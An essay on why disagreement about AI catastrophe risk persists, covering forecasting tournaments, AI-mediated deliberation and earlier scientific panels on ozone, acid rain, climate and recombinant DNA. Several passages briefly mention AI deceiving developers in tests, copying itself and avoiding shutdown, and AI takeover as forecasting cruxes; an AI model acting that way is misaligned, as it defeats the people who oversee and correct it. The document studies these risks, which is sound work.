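Suppose a skeptic gives AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a worried colleague gives it 50%. They then see evidence that both consider ten times likelier if the danger is real. The skeptic's odds become 10 to 99, or about 9%. The colleague's become 10 to 1, or about 91%. Further evidence of the same strength would move them as follows, provided each piece is independent of the others:

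| Pieces of evidence | Skeptic | Worried colleague | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 50% | 49 |
| One | 9% | 91% | 82 |
| Two | 50% | 99% | 49 |
| Three | 91% | 99.9% | 9 |

The first piece of evidence widens the gap between them in percentage points, even though both have reasoned perfectly and the skeptic's estimate has risen ninefold. They eventually agree, but only after a lot of evidence that all points the same way.

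The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the two agree on how strong the evidence is. If a model deceives its developers in a laboratory test, the worried colleague may think this much more likely in a world where AI is dangerous. The skeptic may say that the test was so artificial that it would have produced the same result in either world. The skeptic would then multiply the odds by one, which leaves them unchanged.

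The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson took a harsher view in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). They argued that people rarely have good grounds for trusting their own prior over someone else's, and that most lasting disagreements come from people overrating their own judgment. This is a fair warning to both the skeptic and the colleague, but it doesn't help either of them choose a prior. A compromise halfway between 1% and 50% would be no better justified than the original figures.

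### Two attempts to argue it out

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument could narrow disagreement. It recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats, and asked them how likely each threat was to wipe out humanity. Participants first made forecasts alone. Experts then worked in teams with other experts, and superforecasters with other superforecasters, before the two groups joined mixed teams. Finally, they read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and could earn money by writing explanations that others found persuasive.

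After these four months, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues reported in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) that few people had changed their minds.

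Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since resolved, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. In a 2025 review, the institute found that the experts also did better on the three other AI benchmarks it checked. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and people who predicted the near future well were neither more nor less worried about extinction than others. The results so far are therefore some evidence of who understood the pace of AI, but very little evidence of who was right about the danger.

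People may have failed to converge because they had spread their attention over too many topics and never really engaged with the other side. So in 2023 the institute brought together 22 people for eight weeks to discuss AI alone. Half were experts worried about AI, and half were skeptics, mostly superforecasters. They read arguments, questioned each other and looked for "cruxes", disputed questions whose answers would change their minds.

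*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) found that argument barely narrowed the gap between a group worried about AI and a group of skeptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The paper concluded that misunderstanding was not the main problem, since each side could explain the other's position reasonably well.

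The best crux they found was whether, before 2030, an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. Part of the reason is that both groups expected similar things of the next few years, and an event that both predict can't be used to determine which of them is right. There is also a logical limit on how much anyone can expect to be persuaded, because skeptics who expected the evidence to make them more worried on average should already have been more worried.

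The groups did disagree about the longer run, especially how fast things would change. The skeptics thought society would have time to notice and correct problems, and they demanded strong evidence for claims of an unprecedented disaster. The worried group thought that very capable systems with the wrong goals could take over before anyone fixed them. When the researchers extended the period to a thousand years and included severe harms short of extinction, the forecasts were much closer. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have such effects, and the worried group gave 40%.

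Since then superforecasters have come to expect more of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, roughly halving the gap. Superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. Yet 70% of superforecasters expect AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts. These are not the same experts as in 2022, and the question is milder than one about extinction. Still, it seems two groups can come to agree on how powerful AI will be and continue to disagree on whether that is good.

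### What opponents could sign together

In November 2025, some of the best-known opponents in this debate published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They tried to find where they agreed, a more modest goal than persuading each other. Some of them had written "AI 2027". The others were Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who wrote "AI as Normal Technology". "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new technology, and that people can stay in control of it.

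Its central agreement is conditional, so neither side had to give up its forecast to sign it. Both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning roughly a system that can do any mental task that people can. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future.

They agreed on several other points:

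- AI will be at least as important as the internet.
- Most existing benchmarks will soon be too easy, but AI may still fail at ordinary tasks, and strong AGI may not arrive this decade.
- Nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, so it should not control critical systems.
- Companies should be more transparent and accept outside audits, and governments need more people who understand the industry.
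- A secret "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself inside a company, would be bad, and governments should watch for one.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed with the "AI 2027" team about when strong AGI would come, how fast its effects would spread, and how likely people were to lose control of it. As a result, they also differ widely on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to make society resilient to many kinds of harm, and worry that restricting the technology to a few companies would concentrate power. The "AI 2027" team thinks resilience will not be enough against a superintelligence, and now wants governments to slow or pause frontier development.

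The statement is weak evidence that argument changes minds, since nobody recorded what its authors believed beforehand. They may have held most of these views all along. But readers had good reason to assume they agreed on little, because others so often presented the two accounts as complete opposites. By stating their shared views publicly, the authors made them common knowledge. An official can now support outside audits without first deciding whose forecast to believe.

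### Deliberation among citizens

Ordinary citizens seem to change their views more readily than professional forecasters, at least on policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (James Fishkin, Alice Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019. The voters read balanced briefing materials, talked in small groups with a moderator and questioned experts from both parties. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many participants had probably never heard the other side's best arguments, whereas the skeptics and worriers of 2023 had been reading each other's work for years.

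Such weekends are expensive, which is one reason for trying AI as a mediator. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for this and tested it on more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. They reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Participants worked in groups of about five on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure had five steps:

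1. Each person wrote down an opinion privately.
2. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system chose a winner as if the group had voted.
4. The participants criticized the winning draft.
5. The system wrote new versions that took account of the criticism, and the group chose between them.

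Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The system gave extra weight to dissenters' written criticisms, so the final statements did not simply side with the majority. The researchers then repeated the exercise with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the country, and found similar results.

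The human mediators were other participants paid for good statements, not trained professionals, so 56% is less impressive than it first appears. The system does not check facts, so if all five members of a group share a false belief about AI, it will help them express that belief clearly. Participants never speak to each other, so they may come to like a text without understanding why another member disagrees with them.

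Public acceptance is another obstacle. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans for *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) and found that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be lower in quality. People with a favorable view of AI minded less. An AI-mediated assembly on the risks of AI might therefore put off the people who worry most about those risks.

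In 2023, Meta and Stanford University organized online discussions about chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants in all four countries broadly agreed on a rule that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, as long as users knew. The discussions do not show that deliberation brings people closer on when AGI will arrive, and there is little reason to expect it to, since citizens have no better access to the answer than the experts who disagree.

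Argument works best when the evidence already exists. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to briefly discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot could cite records of what had happened, but no such records exist yet for disagreements about AI in 2035.

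### Do events move people more than arguments do?

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough to show what moves them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario, a figure they later corrected to about 75%. In spring, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had moved his expected date for AI to fully automate coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, all six authors thought one was likely in 2027.

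The biggest reason was a report by METR, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, gaining some 29 points a year on a combined index of tests instead of 15, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed was 0.9 times the old rate, so AI's share was about 0.7 times the old rate, enough on its own to raise the pace to roughly 1.7 times what it had been. In August, none of the authors' models had given more than a 4% chance to an effect that large by November.

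The evidence is weaker than the reaction to it might suggest. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier speed, depending on assumptions about how hard the tests were. The 80% figure was openly a guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this, as 凤凰网 noted, so outsiders cannot check it.

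Other forecasters read the same report and reached different conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Many others remained skeptical. Mowshowitz also complained that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this acceleration. If so, people changed their minds in November less because of the news itself than because they heard it from somebody independent.

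Events changed the larger panel's views much less. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who rated AI's impact in both 2025 and 2026, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, despite nine months of rapid progress. The American public's views have also changed slowly. When pollsters repeated Anthropic's questions in September 2026, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, but the economic growth implied by people's answers had hardly changed.

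It is not quite fair to compare the effect of one report in a week with the apparently smaller effect of the 2023 discussions in eight, because the AI Futures Project changed a date, while the 22 participants were arguing about a catastrophe. The project's forecasters were also unusually easy to persuade. They had published a model that turned measurements of AI progress into dates, so they could see at once that they had been wrong and by how much. People who have never said what would surprise them can fit almost any result into their existing view.

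Faster progress does not settle the dispute about danger either. The worried group of 2023 would take the METR report as a sign that there is less time to prepare. A skeptic could accept its numbers and reply that people have kept control of AI so far. Events that would show which view is right, such as a serious loss of control or a long period of safely using systems far more capable than today's, may come only after governments have made their most important decisions.

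## When did scientific panels settle disputes over earlier hazards?

When governments faced uncertainty about ozone loss, acid rain and climate change, they turned to panels of scientists. The panels settled several disputes about facts, although the decisive report on ozone came after governments had signed a treaty. They were much less successful at settling who should pay.

### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

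Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners, might destroy this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they survive long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits off their chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy ozone repeatedly because each round of reactions releases it. Molina and Rowland based their prediction on chemistry, and nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone. An executive at DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, told a US Senate panel that the prediction was "purely speculative", according to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

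The main events came in an order that many people would not expect:

| Date | What happened | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 28 countries sign the Vienna Convention, which covers research and monitoring but no cuts | A theory with laboratory support |
| May 1985 | British scientists report a "hole" in the ozone layer over Antarctica | A springtime loss of about 40% since 1957, cause unknown |
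| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, under which rich countries must halve their CFC use by 1998 | Several competing explanations of the hole |
| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel publishes its findings | Firm evidence that CFCs are the main cause |

When governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, most scientists considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly because it did not fit their models of ozone loss. Some suspected that unusual air movements, not CFCs, had caused it. On September 16, 1987, the day of the signing, a NASA research plane flying over Antarctica recorded that ozone fell sharply where levels of a chlorine compound rose. These measurements became some of the best evidence for the chemical explanation, but the delegates in Montreal did not have them. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the Senate that the dangers they addressed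 rested on "scientific theories rather than on proven facts" (Benedick, 2005).

The negotiators did have a 1986 assessment by NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and others, which concluded that continued growth in CFCs would eventually cause large ozone losses. Governments therefore agreed that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer before they agreed that CFCs had already done so. Even that agreement was incomplete, since the United States had proposed cuts of 95% and the European Community only a freeze.

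The Ozone Trends Panel brought together more than 100 scientists in October 1986 to settle a narrower question, whether ozone was declining worldwide. Satellites showed a larger decline than ground instruments did. The panel re-examined both sets of data and found that part of the satellite trend came from an instrument that had degraded in orbit. But a real loss remained, including over the heavily populated northern middle latitudes.

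This panel published its findings six months too late to prepare the way for the Montreal Protocol, although Sunstein lists it among the assessments that did. The findings did affect DuPont's position on CFCs. On March 4, 1988, the company's chief executive told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in the chemicals. The panel announced its results on March 15, and on March 24 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs.

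The protocol also requires governments to review its limits at least every four years, using reports from standing panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The *Synthesis of the Reports of the Assessment Panels of the Montreal Protocol* describes how the science panel works. The panel's co-chairs plan the report with a group of researchers, the authors write drafts, and several outside reviewers comment on each chapter by mail. The scientists then meet for a week to agree on the conclusions and finish the summary, without governments negotiating the wording.

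Governments can tighten limits on a chemical that the Montreal Protocol already covers without ratifying a new treaty, so new evidence could change the rules quickly. They try to agree unanimously, but a two-thirds majority that meets certain conditions is enough. The first panels reported in 1989 that halving CFCs would not protect the ozone layer. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and in 1992, after scientists reported worse ozone loss, they moved the date to 1996.

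### Science or self-interest?

Sunstein attributes the Montreal Protocol mainly to national interests, above all those of the United States. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated the treaty's costs and benefits to Americans, in 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| All countries carry out the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| Only the United States does | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |

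On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. It therefore had no reason to cheat and good reason to want others to join. The main analyses of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change, by contrast, suggested that it would cost Americans more than they would gain. The United States rejected it, although scientists had by then agreed that people were affecting the climate.

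The structure of the industry helped too. CFCs came from a small number of chemical companies, and by 1986 American producers were making progress on substitutes and stood to gain from a worldwide market for them. Fifteen producers later sponsored a joint study of alternatives, which the WMO published with the 1989 scientific assessment. Greenhouse gases come from a far wider range of activities. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, criticized Sunstein for underestimating how much this difference matters.

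But science is still part of the explanation, because governments learned from scientists what their interests were. Most of the benefits in the American estimate came from avoiding more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. Producing that number required a model of the ozone layer and research on ultraviolet light. According to a participant quoted by Sunstein, the cost-benefit study was a major break in the arguments inside the Reagan administration.

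DuPont's reversal is further evidence that the science mattered. The company had been working on substitutes for years, and the economics of CFCs can hardly have changed between March 4 and March 24, but the panel reported its findings between those dates. Still, CFCs were not especially profitable for DuPont, and it might have been less willing to accept the same findings if they had threatened most of its business.

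Britain's position shows how strongly commercial interests could delay agreement. British scientists had discovered the ozone hole, yet their government was among the most reluctant in Europe to restrict CFCs because it was protecting exports by Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. The government's position softened once the company saw that it could make money from substitutes.

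### Acid rain: one model for both blocs

Acid rain forms when sulfur and nitrogen pollution from power stations, factories and vehicles dissolves in cloud droplets. In the 1970s Norway and Sweden blamed acid rain for killing fish in their lakes, and blamed countries upwind for much of the pollution. Britain and West Germany doubted this. The wind also carried pollution across the Iron Curtain, so to solve the problem, Western and communist governments had to agree on who was polluting whom.

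In 1979 governments signed a convention that contained hardly any obligations to cut pollution but supported a joint monitoring program. Stations across Europe measured air and rain by common methods. Centers in Oslo and Moscow combined the measurements with data on emissions and weather to estimate how much of each country's sulfur fell on every other country. A Norwegian official could then look up Britain's share of the sulfur falling on Norway in a table based partly on British data.

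The first agreement on cuts was crude. In 1985, 21 countries promised to cut either their sulfur emissions or the amount crossing their borders by 30% from 1980 levels. Britain, Poland and the United States refused to sign. Nobody had calculated that 30% was the right amount. The rule also counted every ton of sulfur equally, although a ton from one power station might fall into the sea and a ton from another on a vulnerable lake.

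Scientists at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) were already building a better tool, the RAINS model. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded the institute, near Vienna, so that researchers from both blocs could work together. RAINS linked estimates of how much pollution a country's energy use would cause, where the pollution would land, and what it would do to soil, lakes and forests. A policymaker could choose an energy plan and pollution controls for a country and see the consequences, according to *Acid Rain*, a history of the project.

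RAINS could also work backwards from a desired result to the cheapest way of achieving it. This required a "critical load", the most sulfur that a given ecosystem can absorb without significant harm, as far as scientists know.

Suppose a lake receives 10 tons of sulfur a year more than its critical load. Country A can cut its emissions for $400 a ton, and 10% of its sulfur lands in the lake. Country B can cut its emissions for $200 a ton, but 2% of its sulfur lands there. Keeping one ton out of the lake costs $4,000 in Country A (400 ÷ 0.10) and $10,000 in Country B (200 ÷ 0.02). The cheapest solution is for Country A to cut 100 tons for $40,000, even though each ton it cuts costs twice as much. The model made this kind of calculation for all of Europe at once.

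The 1994 sulfur protocol replaced the flat rate with different targets for different countries. The RAINS team had shown that equal percentage cuts were an inefficient way to protect ecosystems (Schöpp). Negotiators aimed to close 60% of the gap between the sulfur then falling and the critical loads, and used the RAINS model to work out what cuts that would require. Germany promised to cut its emissions by 83% between 1980 and 2000, and Poland by 37%. Britain accepted an 80% cut but negotiated a later deadline of 2010.

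By 1994, governments agreed on a technical term, on where sulfur went, and roughly on what different measures would cost. Models couldn't determine whether 60% was the right goal or whether Britain deserved ten more years, because those were decisions about priorities. But the delegates could at least see the consequences of each decision.

IIASA's *The RAINS Model* says that a later agreement covering several pollutants "could not have been negotiated" without a model like RAINS. But IIASA was judging its own product, and the 1985 agreement had not needed such a model. West Germany had changed sides in 1982 largely because its own forests seemed to be dying. The Soviet Union had collapsed by the time the 1994 talks ended, and factory closures in eastern Europe made some cuts much easier. RAINS probably influenced how Europe divided the cuts more than whether it made them. Europe's sulfur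 emissions have since fallen by more than 70% from their 1980 level.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, involves governments much more closely in its reports than the ozone panels do. Its members are governments, but unpaid scientists write the reports by reviewing published research. Each cycle includes one report on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on reducing emissions. A report goes through six main steps:

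1. Governments approve its outline.
2. Governments and observer organizations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments have elected, makes the selection.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts comment on it.
4. The authors write a second draft and a short summary for policymakers. Both experts and governments comment.
5. The authors revise the text and answer every comment in writing, while review editors check that they have done so. Governments then comment again on the summary.
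6. Delegates meet the authors and go through the summary line by line. A sentence passes only when no government still objects. Governments then accept the full report as a whole, without editing it.

For the 2021 report on physical science, 234 authors assessed more than 14,000 publications and dealt with about 78,000 comments. The approval meeting took two weeks.

At the last step, governments can weaken or remove sentences, but the authors can reject any sentence that contradicts their chapters. In 2014, governments could not agree on several graphs that grouped countries' emissions by income, and dropped them from a summary. The graphs remained in the full report, which far fewer people read.

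This procedure is slow, but it makes the result hard for governments to disown. A delegate who disputes the summary at a climate summit is disputing a text that their own government approved. The IPCC's facts are close to common knowledge, in the sense of the barbecue puzzle, because every government has watched the others accept them.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's statements about human influence show how such an agreement can grow over three decades:

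| Report | What governments approved about human influence |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming could be due to natural variation; clear detection of the human effect unlikely for a decade or more |
| 1995 | "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence" |
| 2001 | Most of the past 50 years' warming "likely" due to greenhouse gases (at least a 66% chance) |
| 2007 | "Very likely" (at least 90%) |
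| 2013 | People "extremely likely" to be the main cause (at least 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming "unequivocal" |

The word "discernible" came out of a long argument in Madrid in 1995, where Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted anything stronger. The later changes owed more to evidence, as the temperature record grew longer and scientists found patterns that pointed to a particular cause. For example, the upper atmosphere cooled while the air near the ground warmed. Greenhouse gases would produce that combination, but a brighter sun would warm both.

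The IPCC's 1990 report influenced negotiations on the UN climate convention, and its 1995 report contributed to the Kyoto Protocol. The assessment cycle that ended in 2014 helped to inform the temperature goal of the Paris Agreement, according to Carbon Brief's *Why the standoff between nations over the next IPCC reports matters* (2026). Meanwhile, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about 60% between 1990 and 2021, and governments that had agreed on the cause of climate change had still not agreed on how much each of them should give up.

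### Dangers that consensus leaves out

Experts who must agree on a text may also leave out what they understand least. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, September 2007) accused the IPCC of this. The IPCC's report that year projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimeters by 2100. The range left out the possibility that the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would begin to slide into the sea much faster, because existing models could not represent it.

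In early 2002 a large part of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica collapsed within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five meters. Yet as scientists discovered how poor their models were, the top of the official range for sea-level rise fell from 88 centimeters in the 2001 report to 59. Someone planning a sea wall could easily have thought that the risk had shrunk.

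Oppenheimer and colleagues saw a parallel with ozone. Before 1985, most modelers had left out the chemical reactions on particle surfaces that later turned out to explain the ozone hole. Some scientists had been concerned about these reactions, but the assessments played down the problem. The monitoring that governments later expanded under the Vienna Convention was useful because measurements can reveal what every model has missed.

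Solomon, Alley and colleagues, in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), replied for the IPCC authors that Oppenheimer's group had made misleading statements. The report had mentioned faster ice flow and stated that there was "no consensus" on its size. They had a point, because inventing an upper limit would have given readers false confidence. But a number in a summary is much easier to remember than a warning beside it. The IPCC authors could have asked ice experts for their own probability estimates, as Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested, and shown how widely the answers differed.

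Later research mostly supported the critics. By 2010, several assessments had concluded that the sea could rise by more than a meter by 2100, according to RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists. The IPCC also changed its practice. In its 2021 summary, it gave a likely range for each level of emissions and said it could not rule out a rise approaching two meters if emissions were very high. This is a better way to report an unlikely disaster, because experts who disagree about how probable it is can still agree that they cannot rule it out.

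The book chapter *Scientific consensus-seeking* notes that critics also fault seeking consensus for hiding real disagreement among scientists. Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed short, quick reports on particular dangers, perhaps written by competing teams. Such reports could suit AI's extreme risks better than a single comprehensive one.

### A dispute over dates

The IPCC is struggling to agree on when to publish its reports. Since January 2024, governments have argued about whether all three reports of the current cycle should be ready for the second "global stocktake" of progress under the Paris Agreement, which they will complete in late 2028. Such timetables are typically a formality, as the delegation of Antigua and Barbuda pointed out in 2025.

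At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, after nearly three years of negotiation, governments failed for the sixth time to agree on a timetable for the IPCC's reports. They had narrowed it to four options, which Bomzan (2026) lists in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. The last report would appear in September 2028 under the fastest option and ten months later, in July 2029, under the slowest.

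Many rich countries, small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, arguing that a slower schedule would protect scientific quality and give governments with few experts enough time to review the drafts (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*). The concern about capacity is reasonable, but it cannot explain the whole dispute, because the least developed countries have some of the fewest experts and still want the faster schedule. Oil exporters also have an obvious interest in a stocktake that lacks the newest evidence.

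Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed a decision on the AR7 timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing all the reports in time for the stocktake would require a decision before the end of 2026. Unless that deadline is flexible, the governments that wanted a delay have got one without winning a scientific argument.

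### Why some assessments gain influence

The political scientist Peter Haas argued that governments facing an unfamiliar problem turn to what he called an "epistemic community". In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), he defined this as a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem
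- standards for judging evidence
- a common policy goal

Such a network has most influence where its members gain positions or allies in government.

Haas applied the idea to ozone, where atmospheric scientists worked closely with officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN Environment Programme. The idea helps to explain why the same evidence had more effect in Washington than in London, where producers had better access. But producers' interests also differed between the two countries, so the ozone case alone cannot show how much this network of scientists and officials contributed. AI experts do not yet form a single community in Haas's sense, because they disagree about what would cause a catastrophe.

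In *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003) and related work, David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues identified three qualities that make an assessment useful to the people who are supposed to act on it. Each quality depends on the audience. An assessment is salient if it answers a question its users need to decide, credible if they trust the evidence, and legitimate if they think the process treated their interests and values fairly. An assessment can be strong on one quality and too weak on another.

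RAINS had salience because delegates could use it to find out what a proposal would cost their own countries. The Ozone Trends Panel gained credibility by checking conflicting instruments against each other. The IPCC ran into a problem of legitimacy in 1995, when economists preparing one of its reports valued a life in a rich country at up to 15 times a life in a poor one. They were following a standard method based on what people can afford to pay for safety, but they presented a judgment about priorities as if it were a fact. Delegates from developing countries were outraged, and governments distanced themselves from the calculation in their summary.

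Improving one quality can damage another. Line-by-line approval adds legitimacy by giving governments a say, but it takes time, and a report loses much of its salience if it arrives after the decision. The ozone panels, the AI Safety Report and the UN Panel do not use line-by-line approval. The ozone record suggests that governments will act on a text they have not negotiated if they trust the process that produced it.

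All three cases support starting joint measurement early, before anyone knows whom the results will embarrass. Governments agreed to monitor sulfur and ozone while they still disagreed about cuts, and the IPCC relied on weather records that countries had exchanged for decades. The cases also support including experts from the countries most likely to object. A Moscow center helped calculate sulfur flows, and Saudi delegates took part in approving the IPCC's findings on human influence.

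Repeated assessment was just as important, particularly where governments could revise their decisions afterwards. The first ozone limits were too weak, but governments drew directly on new reports to strengthen them. The IPCC has also repeated its assessments, but governments have no comparable way to turn its new findings into tighter limits.

The IPCC reached agreement on the facts while remedies were still expensive, so agreement did not depend on cheap remedies, though they made action much easier. Governments also did not need certainty to begin. At Vienna in 1985 they had only a theory of ozone loss, and they could agree only to monitor for it together.

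## Why did agreement stay partial in biotechnology?

Biologists and governments have tried since the 1970s to agree on the dangers of several biotechnologies, and each time they agreed only in part. More evidence settled the argument about splicing genes in laboratories, but not the one about eating genetically modified crops.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s scientists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another. They hoped to make bacteria that produce insulin. But the bacterium they mostly used, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and they feared creating a new disease by accident. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to pause experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes for toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses.

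In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. They did not agree on how dangerous the work was, but they agreed that containment should match the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. The lowest required lab coats and no eating at the bench, and the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered air. For riskier work, scientists also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments had to wait, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs.

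This was what Sunstein called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept the same rules without agreeing on the reasons for them. A scientist who thought the danger was tiny could accept strict rules for now, because the statement said that many hazards might prove "less serious and/or less probable than we now suspect."

The risks did prove less serious than first feared. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the Asilomar principles into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them in steps listed in Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982). In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with the strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. Years without an accident under looser rules are better evidence that strict containment was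 unnecessary than years without one under strict containment, which may itself have prevented accidents. In 2025 the microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall called the original fears greatly overstated in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

The NIH did not need a law to regulate recombinant DNA research, because it paid for most of that research and could withdraw its grants. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979 and passed none.

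The Asilomar group could agree partly because of who was there and what they left out. Most were American scientists. Nobody came from China or from Science for the People, a left-wing group that opposed genetic engineering. One of that group's members thought that inviting a single critic to join 150 scientists would have been a set-up.

The organizers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. In his opening remarks, David Baltimore called the new technique "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against engineering microbes for military use, but the organizers left this out, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*. In the terms of today's AI debate, the meeting covered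 safety but not security. Soviet scientists attended, and their government had already started a secret program, code-named FERMENT, to make weapons with recombinant DNA.

### A weapons ban that nobody can check

Shortly after Asilomar, an American arms control official told Baltimore that a treaty already covered weapons made with recombinant DNA. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, came into force a month after the meeting and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. In 1980 its members confirmed that the ban included these weapons. Two years later the NIH's advisory committee decided against adding its own ban because it thought the convention was broad enough.

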